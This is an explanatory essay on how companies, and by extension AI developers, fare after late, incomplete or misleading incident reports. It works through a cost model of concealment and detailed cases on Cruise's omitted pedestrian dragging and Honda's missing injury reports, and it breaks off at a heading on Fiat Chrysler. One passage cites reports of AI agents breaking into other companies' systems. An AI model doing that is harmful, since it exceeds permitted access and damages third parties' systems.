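# What happens to AI developers after incomplete or misleading incident disclosure

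## Incident reports and the incentive to withhold them

An incident report is a company's account of an accident, a data breach or a dangerous malfunction, given to a regulator, an affected party or the public. Carmakers, airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have filed such reports for decades. California and the European Union now also require them from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These duties are new and narrow, and Fischer and Presta (2026) argue in *AI Goes Off Script* that AI companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report. Older industries have a longer record of companies that reported late, left out the worst facts or kept quiet, and of what happened to them. That record is the best available guide to how an AI developer might fare after doing the same.

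Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which looks at reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, uses the word for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are far more common. In one hospital study the paper cites, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The reporting threshold, the level of harm or danger at which a duty to report begins, is usually death, serious injury or something comparably grave, so most of what a company knows about its own near misses falls below it.

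### Who receives a report

Who receives an incident report depends on the kind of harm. Companies report crashes to a safety regulator, which in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes. The most urgent reports are due within five calendar days of the company learning of the crash. When personal data leak in the EU, companies have 72 hours to report to a data protection authority, the public body that enforces privacy law.

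In the US, investors and the people affected by an incident also have some right to be told about it, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). A listed company that judges a cybersecurity incident to be material to investors must disclose it within four business days. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals when certain personal information is exposed. The general public has the weakest claim to disclosure, because no broad US rule obliges an AI developer to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

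Regulators rely on a company's own account of an incident because the company holds the evidence, such as sensor recordings, server logs and repair records. Often nobody else knows that anything happened. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA calls company crash reports "a primary source of information" about possible defects in automated vehicles. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database. The reporting deadline also often runs from a decision the company itself makes, such as whether a breach is material.

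Outsiders do discover AI incidents. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, covers a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little human direction) broke into other companies' systems. The public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the AI firms themselves. The brief does not list legal reporting channels among these sources, although several jurisdictions already had them.

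### Five kinds of disclosure failure

A company can fail its audience in at least five ways, and the cases in later sections mix them.

- Silence: the company tells nobody. Uber kept a 2016 breach of its users' and drivers' data secret for about a year.
- Lateness: the report arrives after the reporting deadline. Booking.com learned of a data breach on 13 January 2019 and told the Dutch authority on 7 February, 22 days too late, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach* (the EDPB is the board of EU privacy regulators).
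- Omission of a key fact: the company files a report without the detail that matters most. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported a 2023 crash to NHTSA and left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.
- A false statement: Blackbaud, which sells donor-management software to charities, announced in July 2020 that a ransomware attacker had not reached donors' bank details or social security numbers. The attacker had, as the SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, found.
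- A narrow reading of the reporting threshold: Honda took the phrase "notice received by a manufacturer" to exclude certain third-party documents about deaths and injuries, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 2014 records its admission that this was wrong.

Omission is what the rest of this account calls incomplete disclosure. Silence and narrow readings produce underreporting, fewer reports than the rules require.

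Narrow readings are hard to police because the company can point to the text of the rule. Wei and Heim give the example of US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification. Companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key, because the data were technically encrypted.

Courts do not treat the five alike either, and silence can be the safer choice. A US securities rule, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids a company to omit material facts when the omission makes its other statements misleading. Investors in Macquarie sued the company under that rule for failing to disclose information that a separate rule required. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the company because, as SCOTUSblog explains, Rule 10b-5(b) covers a "half-truth" but not a "pure omission". The SEC can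 still enforce the duty to disclose, but a cautious lawyer could conclude that a partial account of an incident invites a private claim that no account at all would avoid.

### What a company can lose

Fines are the most visible consequence, and they vary widely. Booking.com paid €475,000 and Honda paid $70 million. A regulator that licenses an activity can also suspend the permit, which may hurt a company with one product more than any fine. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to specific duties. Honda's order required written reporting procedures, yearly staff training and outside audits with published results.

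Prosecutors can bring criminal charges against the firm or a person who hid the facts. They sometimes reach a deferred prosecution agreement with a firm, in which they file a charge and later drop it if the firm meets their terms. Private parties can sue. Merken and Scarcella add that the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could pursue a company that conceals known dangers while advertising its products as safe. Customers, business partners and investors can also stop dealing with the company.

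The company would have suffered some of these losses even if it had been candid about the incident, so only the losses caused by concealment bear on the decision to report.

### When honesty is the cheaper choice

A small calculation makes the incentive explicit. Let R be the cost of honest reporting: the recall, the lawsuits over the accident, the customers who go elsewhere. Let p be the chance that someone discovers a concealment. If that happens, the company pays R anyway, and on top of it a penalty F for hiding the incident and other losses L, such as a lost permit or a collapse of trust. A company that conceals therefore expects to pay p(R + F + L), while a company that reports pays R for certain. Reporting is cheaper when

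p(R + F + L) > R

Subtracting pR from both sides and dividing by p gives the condition in its more useful form:

F + L > R(1 − p)/p

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds against discovery, so the extra punishment for hiding an incident has to exceed the cost of reporting it honestly, R, multiplied by those odds. The results for R = $100 million are as follows.

| Chance of discovery, p | F + L must exceed |
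|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1,900 million |
| 0.2 | $400 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million |
| 0.8 | $25 million |

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $100 million. If the company expects a 20% chance that concealment would be discovered, reporting saves money only if discovery would add more than $400 million to that loss. If the chance is 80%, the threshold falls to $25 million. A small fine therefore does little by itself to encourage reporting. Blackbaud settled with the SEC for $3 million. If concealment added only that much to the hypothetical company's loss, reporting would save money only if the chance of discovery were above 97%.

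Where no duty to report exists, F is zero and only L remains. A US lab that sees alarming behaviour in an internal test, with no breach and no injured party, is roughly in this position. Such an incident is also the least likely to be discovered, because a near miss leaves no victim to complain.

Policy can also lower R. Part of that cost is legal exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how companies bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Another part is commercial. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, notes that firms underreport because they fear exposing intellectual property. It gives EU aviation as a counterexample, where regulation combines mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details.

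American aviation has a voluntary reporting system. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim count over two million reports since 1975. They also report that only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined when the railroad regulator copied the design. Lowering R therefore helps, but a company that expects no benefit from reporting may still not join. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests pairing reporting systems with a safe harbour, meaning reduced or no penalties for those who report promptly and fully, or with another incentive.

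### Kaplow and Shavell's model

The standard treatment of this problem is *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), in which Kaplow and Shavell ask why so many laws invite people to turn themselves in. In their model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines people at random with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it catches. Someone who confesses pays a smaller sum r and escapes examination. A rational offender confesses if r ≤ ps. This is the condition above, with r for R and s for R + F + L. If p is 0.2 and r is $100 million, s must be at least $500 million, so F + L must be at least $400 million.

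Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that r should equal the expected sanction for offenders who don't confess. Suppose offenders face a $10 million sanction and a 20% chance of examination, so their expected cost is $2 million. If those who confess pay $2 million, they lose nothing by confessing, so they do. (They assume that people who are indifferent tell the truth, but setting r slightly lower would make this assumption unnecessary.) The expected cost of the act is unchanged, so it is deterred as much as before, and the authority saves the money it would have spent examining people who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because a certain payment replaces a gamble. The same argument applies to accidents, where a firm takes precautions against a spill and reports one if it happens.

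The discount for coming forward should therefore be large when the authority would probably never have found out, and small when investigators already hold the evidence. If the discount is so deep that r falls below ps, companies still report, but the expected penalty for the harmful act is lower and they have less reason to prevent it. A safe harbour for AI incidents would face the same trade-off.

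Kaplow and Shavell then allow for acts of differing seriousness. This version fits incomplete disclosure better, because an offender can admit to something minor to hide something serious. Suppose reporting a minor incident costs $10 million, reporting a grave one costs $60 million, and the authority can take at most $210 million. Passing off a grave incident as minor saves $50 million but risks another $200 million, so to deter this the authority has to check at least a quarter of the minor reports. Reporting nothing saves $60 million but risks $210 million, so the authority also has to check about 29% of those who stay silent. It doesn't need to check reports of grave incidents, since nobody gains by inventing one.

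Under the best scheme, regulators give the most scrutiny to companies that report little or nothing. In practice, regulators tend to start with the reports they receive. NHTSA uses its crash reports to choose which crashes to follow up, which is sensible for finding defects but directs attention to companies that reported something.

In the model, everyone ends up telling the truth. Kaplow and Shavell knew that this does not happen in practice, and attributed it to reductions in the sanction that are too small, people who underestimate the sanction or do not realise what they have done, and people who know that their own chance of detection is unusually low. They thought real incentives to report were often weak because the reduction for confessing was modest even where punishment was far from certain. The model is also hard to apply to a large company. The authority in the model sets r,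 but much of a company's R comes from customers, plaintiffs and competitors, and a regulator cannot reduce that part.

### What the calculation leaves out

Both versions treat the company as one person who knows what happened and weighs the costs. But at Blackbaud, technology and customer relations staff learned within days that the July 2020 announcement was wrong and did not tell the senior managers responsible for disclosure. The company's next quarterly report also omitted what the staff had learned, according to The Record's *Blackbaud to pay $3 million settlement to SEC over 'misleading' ransomware disclosure*. On this account, the managers who would have had to weigh R against the risk of discovery did not know that the announcement was wrong. A higher penalty could have changed the outcome only indirectly, by giving the company a reason beforehand to make sure that such news reached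 senior managers.

Managers may also hide an incident that shareholders would be better off disclosing, if they expect to lose their jobs when the report is filed or to have left before anyone discovers the concealment. Fines on the company barely affect them. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes to reward corporate reporting reduce the company's sanction and often protect the employees involved too. Schemes for employees who report on their own are rare and do not systematically address the company's share of the punishment. Criminal liability for individuals changes managers' incentives in a way that a corporate fine does not, but it also gives a frightened employee a stronger reason to keep quiet about a mistake already made.

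Companies also fail to report incidents through plain error. Honda attributed some of its missing death and injury reports to staff who had not entered a date in a database, and others to faulty computer code. It also cited its narrow reading of the rule, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the underreporting came from carelessness and how much from a convenient interpretation that nobody cared to question. NHTSA fined the company either way. But a fine cannot deter a company from an omission it has not noticed, so for missing dates and bad code, the audits and training in the consent order were probably more useful.

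## Cruise and the pedestrian dragging left out of its reports

In 2023 Cruise ran a paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco and wanted to expand it. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of the company. Three agencies oversaw the cars: NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to carry passengers. On the night of 2 October one of the cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The next day Cruise described the crash to all three agencies, but its staff did not mention the dragging in any of those conversations.

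Most of what is known about the company's side comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired three weeks later to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) published their report that January. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's entirely, although the firm was working for both companies.

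### The crash and the next morning

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman walked into a crosswalk against a red light and stopped in the lane of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane and drove off. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it.

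The car was programmed to travel up to 100 feet in search of a safe place to stop. According to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the car stopped after about 20 feet because one wheel was spinning on the woman's leg and the car's systems misinterpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her.

The best footage Cruise had that night was a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car alone. One vice-president wrote to a colleague, "We are under siege," and managers spent much of the night trying to correct the stories.

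At 3:45 a.m. the company's director of systems integrity posted a message in the incident's online channel, which had 77 employees. He had worked out from the car's data that it had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and he replied that he believed so. More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. crisis call where the dragging was discussed. A 45-second video of it reached the incident channel at 6:28, and senior leaders discussed the matter again at 6:45, before Cruise had met any regulator.

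Some people may have known about the dragging earlier. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening, partly because of the layoffs that followed the crash. Quinn Emanuel learned only afterwards that one remote operator had described seeing the car "already pulling over to the side". Of the two operators it then approached, one declined an interview and the other did not reply.

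### What each agency saw and heard

Cruise's plan for every meeting on 3 October was that the director of systems integrity would play the 45-second video from his home computer and his colleagues would wait for questions. Several of them told the lawyers that "the video speaks for itself".

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise staff discussed the dragging at length. According to notes taken at the time, a deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved. They chose to show the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". But the home internet connection was poor, and the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two people remembered the presenter pausing it after the impact to take questions and never restarting it. NHTSA's staff did not ask about the dragging, and Cruise's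 staff did not bring it up. A Cruise lawyer who had attended told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

The DMV meeting, at 11:30 a.m., is the most disputed. Three hours earlier, Cruise's head of government affairs had emailed the DMV's director a summary that left out the dragging. The California DMV (2023) stated in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several of Cruise's attendees remembered playing the full video, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video and that the officials had quite possibly been unable to see the end of it. Nobody disputes that Cruise's staff failed to tell the officials about the dragging.

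A Cruise employee phoned the utilities commission about the collision. Kong (2023), the analyst who took the call, recalled in her sworn *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* hearing that the car had stopped immediately after the collision. She also swore that Cruise did not offer her any video. The employee remembered offering it and being turned down. Internal messages support his account, including one from 10 October, before the disagreement arose. By both accounts, he did not mention the dragging.

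Only the last meeting of the day, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, went as planned. The video played without trouble, and officials watched it as many as half a dozen times. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two Cruise employees in the meeting were seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The video was clear enough for anyone who could see it properly, which makes the silence in the earlier meetings harder to excuse, because the presenter knew that the video wasn't playing properly and what it would have shown.

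### The two federal reports

At the time, NHTSA's Standing General Order required a written report within one day of the company learning of the crash and an update on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had assigned the reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. His colleagues edited the draft, changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but none of them raised the dragging. He filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, 57 minutes after Cruise had sent NHTSA the video.

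For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular" on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates of any kind, and reported that. No lawyer checked the report, and Cruise's procedures did not require it. NHTSA dates the report to 11 October, five days after Forbes published a story about the dragging.

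Some employees later argued that the form required only an account of the collision itself, a narrow reading like Honda's. A lawyer drafted a similar defence for a staff meeting, saying that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on holiday when the crash happened, also thought the report should have included the dragging.

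The third report, filed on 3 November, was the first to describe the car "pulling the individual forward". GM had pressed for the change, though one Cruise lawyer thought it unnecessary because a recall notice would soon contain the same information.

As at Blackbaud, the person writing the disclosure did not know what others at the company knew. But at Cruise, senior leaders and some of the lawyers responsible for the reports knew about the dragging before the first report went out.

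### What Cruise told the press

Shortly after midnight on 3 October, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know that this was misleading, but senior communications staff knew by 7 a.m. The leadership decided not to correct the company's public statement, partly to avoid a second round of news coverage. Until well into the afternoon, staff kept giving reporters the line and privately showing them a clip that ended at the moment of impact. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

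A San Francisco politician told Forbes about the dragging. When the reporter asked Cruise on 5 October whether this was true, the company decided not to answer. Cruise withdrew the "complete stop" line on 13 October, after one of its lawyers objected.

Cruise first publicly acknowledged that its car had dragged the woman 20 feet in a blog post on 24 October, about 20 minutes after losing its permits. In the post, Cruise also claimed that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies, including the full video. The commission had received the video only on 19 October, after formally requesting it. In the written answers sent with the video, Cruise described the car pulling out of its lane but did not mention the woman underneath.

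### Whether Cruise meant to deceive

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. Its main argument is that a plan to hide the dragging from the DMV would make no sense, since Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same afternoon.

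That is a good argument against a plan to hide the dragging permanently, but a weaker one against the suspicion that some staff noticed the DMV had missed it and chose to say nothing. Interviewees gave second-hand accounts of employees saying after the DMV meeting that they were "lucky they didn't ask" and had "dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied, correctly, that relief after the meeting does not prove employees had intended to withhold the dragging. But engineers presented a detailed analysis of the dragging to Cruise's leaders that same afternoon, and nobody called the DMV. The good faith shown to city officials is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the employees who argued for showing them the full video had not yet watched it.

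The California agencies did not have to decide whether Cruise intended to mislead them. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by omitting essential facts, whatever the company intended. Federal prosecutors did have to show intent, because they charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record in order to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

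The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding, and neither is ideal evidence. Cruise and GM paid for the firm's investigation, and a company offered a deferred prosecution agreement has good reason to accept wording it might have fought at trial. Based on the documents, the federal reports look mostly like carelessness by people who should have known better. The statements to the press were a deliberate choice. The DMV's case is the least clear, since the omission may have started with a bad connection and continued because correcting the record would have been uncomfortable.

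### The permit suspension

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine of the car's cameras. Cruise showed a longer video three days later, but it had only six camera views and left out the low front angles that captured the movement best. After officials objected, Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV official told Cruise that it had misled the department, and a highway patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

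The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, two for each suspended permit. For the permit to run a commercial service, the DMV cited unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. For the permit to test without a driver, it cited an immediate danger to the public and an "act or omission" that made testing an unreasonable risk. In its order on the testing permit, the DMV described the danger as a car that might drag a pedestrian again. It identified the omission as Cruise's failure on 3 October to disclose the dragging, which had hindered the DMV's ability to judge whether the cars were safe.

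Either kind of ground could have supported a suspension, so it is uncertain what the DMV would have done if Cruise had been candid. A rough comparison is the August 2023 collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, which sent the car's passenger to hospital. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. The October crash was worse and revealed a more alarming fault, so Cruise might have been suspended even if it had been candid, but it would probably have found it easier to get its permits back.

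The DMV's suspension of Cruise's permits had some advantages over a fine as a penalty. It took effect at once, without proof of intent, and requesting a hearing did not pause it. It also had no end date. A fine would have ended once Cruise paid it, but the DMV could keep the suspension in place until Cruise satisfactorily explained why it had not shared complete and unedited data at the start and what it had changed since. Cruise could still test with a human safety driver, but it could not carry passengers in driverless cars in California. The commission's passenger authorisation depended on the DMV permit, so Cruise lost that as well.

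### The other consequences

| Date | Consequence | Ground | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends two permits | Unsafe cars; misrepresentation and omission | No fine |
| 2 November 2023 | Recall of 950 driving systems | Faulty response to a collision | Cost of a software fix |
| November 2023 | Chief executive and product chief resign | None | – |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise cuts 24% of its workforce | None | – |
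| By May 2024 | Settlement with the pedestrian | Her injuries | $8–12 million, according to press reports |
| June 2024 | Utilities commission penalty | Information withheld for 15 days | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA consent order | Two incomplete crash reports | $1,500,000 |
| November 2024 | Deferred prosecution agreement | False record in a federal investigation | $500,000 |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stops funding robotaxis | Business decision | Over $10 billion spent since 2016 |

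The commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days between the phone call of 3 October and 18 October, the day before Cruise handed over the video. Cruise had first offered $75,000. At a hearing in February 2024, the judge asked why it should pay less than $112,500, and Cruise's president raised the offer on the spot, Local News Matters reported. Claims Journal (2024) called the final sum the maximum allowed, which is true under the passenger-carrier statute that the commission applied. The commission's ruling had also cited a general utilities law that allows penalties of up to $100,000 per offence and can count each day as a separate offence. At that rate, the penalty for 15 days would have been $1.5 million.

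NHTSA's consent order required Cruise to submit a plan for better crash reporting and then report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise also had to meet with the agency every quarter, with GM present. The order ran for two years, to September 2026, and NHTSA could extend it by another year.

The criminal fine was smaller, but the agreement left a charge pending against the company for three years, until November 2027 on its original terms. It also requires a safety compliance programme, yearly reports and cooperation with investigators. Prosecutors said they were lenient partly because, after the crash, Cruise had investigated itself, published the results, shared privileged documents and parted with the employees it held responsible. Cruise was charged even though NHTSA already had the video when the company filed its false report,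 so handing over the evidence did not excuse Cruise from describing what the video showed.

None of these payments compensated investors. In January 2024, Cruise disclosed that the SEC and the Justice Department were both investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive. GM shareholders also sued.

### Fines and commercial losses

The three official payments total $2,112,500. GM lost about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, or roughly $7.4 million a day, so the payments equalled about seven hours of losses. The reported settlement with the pedestrian was roughly four to six times as large as the three payments combined.

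Some of the consequences have a clear cause. The recall and the settlement followed from the crash, and Cruise would have faced both even if it had told every agency everything on the first morning. The three fines followed from the omissions, as did many of the departures. By January 2024, 11 employees directly or indirectly involved in the regulatory briefings had left, and Cruise was replacing leaders in its legal, government affairs and communications teams.

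The causes of the layoffs and GM's exit are harder to identify. Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country on 26 October 2023, two days after California's order, to examine the safety risk and rebuild public trust. With no driverless service to run and its expansion on hold, it had less work for its staff. But GM had already lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in 2022. GM kept funding the company after the suspension, adding $850 million in June 2024. When it stopped the funding that December, GM cited the time and money needed to build up the business and growing competition in robotaxis.

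The omissions therefore did not cause Cruise's failure by themselves. They probably lost it time and goodwill, which it could not easily spare while it was losing billions of dollars a year and Waymo, its main rival, kept operating. Most of the $10 billion had been spent before the crash, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to concealment, as retellings of the case sometimes imply.

Cruise also gained very little from its silence. By the calculation in the previous section, concealment can benefit a company only when discovery is unlikely. NHTSA and three city departments had seen or received the video by the end of the first day, so the DMV was almost certain to find out. Cruise's silence delayed the DMV's full view of the crash by ten days. Nobody at Cruise seems to have made this calculation. Different teams briefed different agencies, and no one compared what each agency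 had been able to see.

### How Cruise reported afterwards

Cruise became more forthcoming after it lost its permits. It released the law firm's findings in full, including embarrassing internal messages. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA and amended four, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details about what the driving system had done. The October 2023 omission was therefore the worst example of a wider pattern of incomplete reporting, which came to light only because NHTSA was already investigating. In its settlement with the commission, Cruise agreed to hand over reports on its collisions in California.

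No one knows whether the improvement would have lasted. Cruise's first regular reports under the consent order were due in late November 2024, and GM ended the robotaxi business about two weeks later. Cruise had not resumed driverless service in California by then, so it never had to apply its new procedures to another serious crash on a busy commercial service.

### California's new reporting rules

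The crash exposed a gap in California's rules. The DMV had a collision form that asked for a written description of the accident, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars on a testing permit. The car in the October crash was running under a deployment permit, so Cruise did not file the form. The DMV had to rely on an email, a meeting and a video.

The California Public Utilities Commission acted first, with its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which covers companies that carry passengers. The DMV completed its own overhaul in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the new rules expand collision reporting and require data on mileage, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck. The DMV, which in October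 2023 waited three days for footage it had requested from Cruise, also gained the power to demand specific information about an incident on a public road.

The California DMV also dropped a long-standing requirement that companies report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, even as a precaution. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explained that these figures gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only the cases in which a driver took over because a system failure had affected the driving. This saves work for companies and the DMV, but it also lets each company decide which takeovers count as failures.

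Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices give the DMV information that does not depend on the company's own account.

The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive. In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it can now order such a cut. A regulator that can only make requests or impose a full suspension may hesitate to punish a poor report about a minor crash. A limit on fleet size is easier to impose, and it could still cost a company trying to grow far more than $112,500.

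## Missing and late crash reports at Honda, Fiat Chrysler and Tesla

Honda failed to report 1,729 deaths and injuries to NHTSA over eleven years, a much larger omission than Cruise's, which was one fact missing from two federal reports. Fiat Chrysler's reports had similar gaps for slightly longer. Honda and Fiat Chrysler each paid $70 million. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla, whose cars account for most of the driver-assistance crashes reported to the agency, since August 2025 for filing reports months late. Because all three companies answered to the same agency, their cases are easier to compare than most.

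### Early-warning reports

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after more than 270 people died in rollover crashes of Ford Explorers with faulty tyres, according to Fox Business' *Fiat Chrysler Slapped with $70 Million Fine*. The act requires carmakers to send NHTSA early-warning reports, which are meant to help it spot dangerous defects while casualties are still few. The requirement covers makers of at least 5,000 light vehicles, as NHTSA explained when it opened its Honda inquiry. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, they must list every death or injury for which someone made a claim or told them a possible defect was to blame. They must also report totals of warranty claims, property damage claims and customer complaints.

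The list of deaths and injuries includes only those reported in writing, either in a claim, which demands money or other relief, or in a notice. If an injured driver only phones the company, the call goes into the complaint totals. Vehicles more than ten years old are exempt.

### How Honda missed 1,729 incidents

Honda's legal department kept its injury claims in a case management system with separate date fields for oral and written claims. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014) found that the software that compiled the early-warning reports skipped every claim with no written date. Customers often phoned first, so an assistant opened a file and left the written date blank. When a letter arrived later, the incident became reportable, but nobody filled in the date. The assistants did not know that this field determined whether a claim was reported to NHTSA,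 and the 2007 and 2011 manuals did not include this information.

A second fault had the same effect. The legal department sorted allegations under hundreds of codes, which the software translated into about 20 federal categories. Some general codes had no federal equivalent, so if an assistant chose "brakes" instead of a more detailed code such as "lack of anti-lock brakes", the software could drop the claim.

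Honda (2014) attributes 431 of the missing incidents to these two faults. The other 1,298 came from the narrow reading described earlier. If an injured person only phoned, and a Honda investigator then obtained the police report, Honda did not count the report as a notice it had "received". Klein's reviewers checked 2,306 files that the software might have skipped, and about three-quarters were reportable under a broader reading.

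Klein found no sign of deliberate concealment. The assistants had also left the date field blank for pressure washers and rototillers, which the reporting rules do not cover. The missing claims involved many different faults, and the car models appeared roughly in proportion to their sales. This is good evidence that the assistants did not leave the date field blank to hide claims, but it comes from only 396 claims in the first stage of Klein's review. It also does not explain the 1,298 incidents that Honda excluded because of how it read the rule. Klein's law firm already worked for Honda, which gave it the audit under their existing arrangement.

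### How the gap came to light

A Honda employee noticed in 2011 that the date field might be distorting the reports, but apparently nobody followed this up. In January 2012, NHTSA staff compared the early-warning database with a list of injuries from ruptured Takata airbags, which Honda had sent them separately, and found that the database was missing about half a dozen incidents. They phoned Honda, which promised to investigate and report back but never did. Klein could not establish why, and suggested that everyone who knew of the problem may have thought someone else was dealing with it.

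Honda tried to fix the problem internally. In March 2012, an office manager told staff to enter all new injury claims as written claims, and Honda retrieved just over 100 old files for review. But it did not commission Klein's audit until September 2014, and it told NHTSA about roughly 400 missing incidents in October. NHTSA opened a formal inquiry on 30 October, almost three years after its staff had found the discrepancy.

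Nawaguna (2015) reported that eight of the missing incidents involved ruptured Takata airbags. Klein found that Honda had told NHTSA about these incidents in the separate airbag investigation. One incident was the death of Ashley Parham, which Honda learned of in May 2009 and described to NHTSA that September. Her death never appeared in an early-warning report because the written date was blank. Anyone searching the early-warning database for a pattern would still have missed these eight cases.

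### The $70 million penalty

Honda's $70 million penalty consisted of two $35 million fines, one for failing to report the deaths and injuries and one for failing to report warranty and similar data. The U.S. Department of Transportation noted that Congress had capped the fine for a related series of violations at $35 million, so each fine was the maximum.

Because of the $35 million cap, the length of the violation had almost no effect on the penalty. The daily maximum was $7,000 per violation, so if each of the 1,729 missing death or injury reports counted as a violation, the penalty would have reached the cap in about three days. Honda underreported for eleven years and paid about $20,000 per missing incident.

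The settlement also gave Honda a reason to report its past incidents fully. Honda had to send NHTSA the missing reports, and in return NHTSA released it from civil fines for all its early-warning violations up to that point, including any that the late reports revealed. After signing, Honda would face no further fines for reporting another hundred missing incidents, so the extra penalty for confessing, in the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, was zero.

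Honda said it would go beyond the rules by reporting oral claims of death or injury as well as written ones, so that one blank field could no longer cause a claim to be left out. Klein also described a new quarterly comparison between the claims Honda opened and those it identified for possible reporting. According to NHTSA's *Honda EWR Reporting* (2016), the agency closed the inquiry in April 2016 because Honda had completed its obligations, but added that this was not a judgement on Honda's performance.

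### Fiat Chrysler's similar failure

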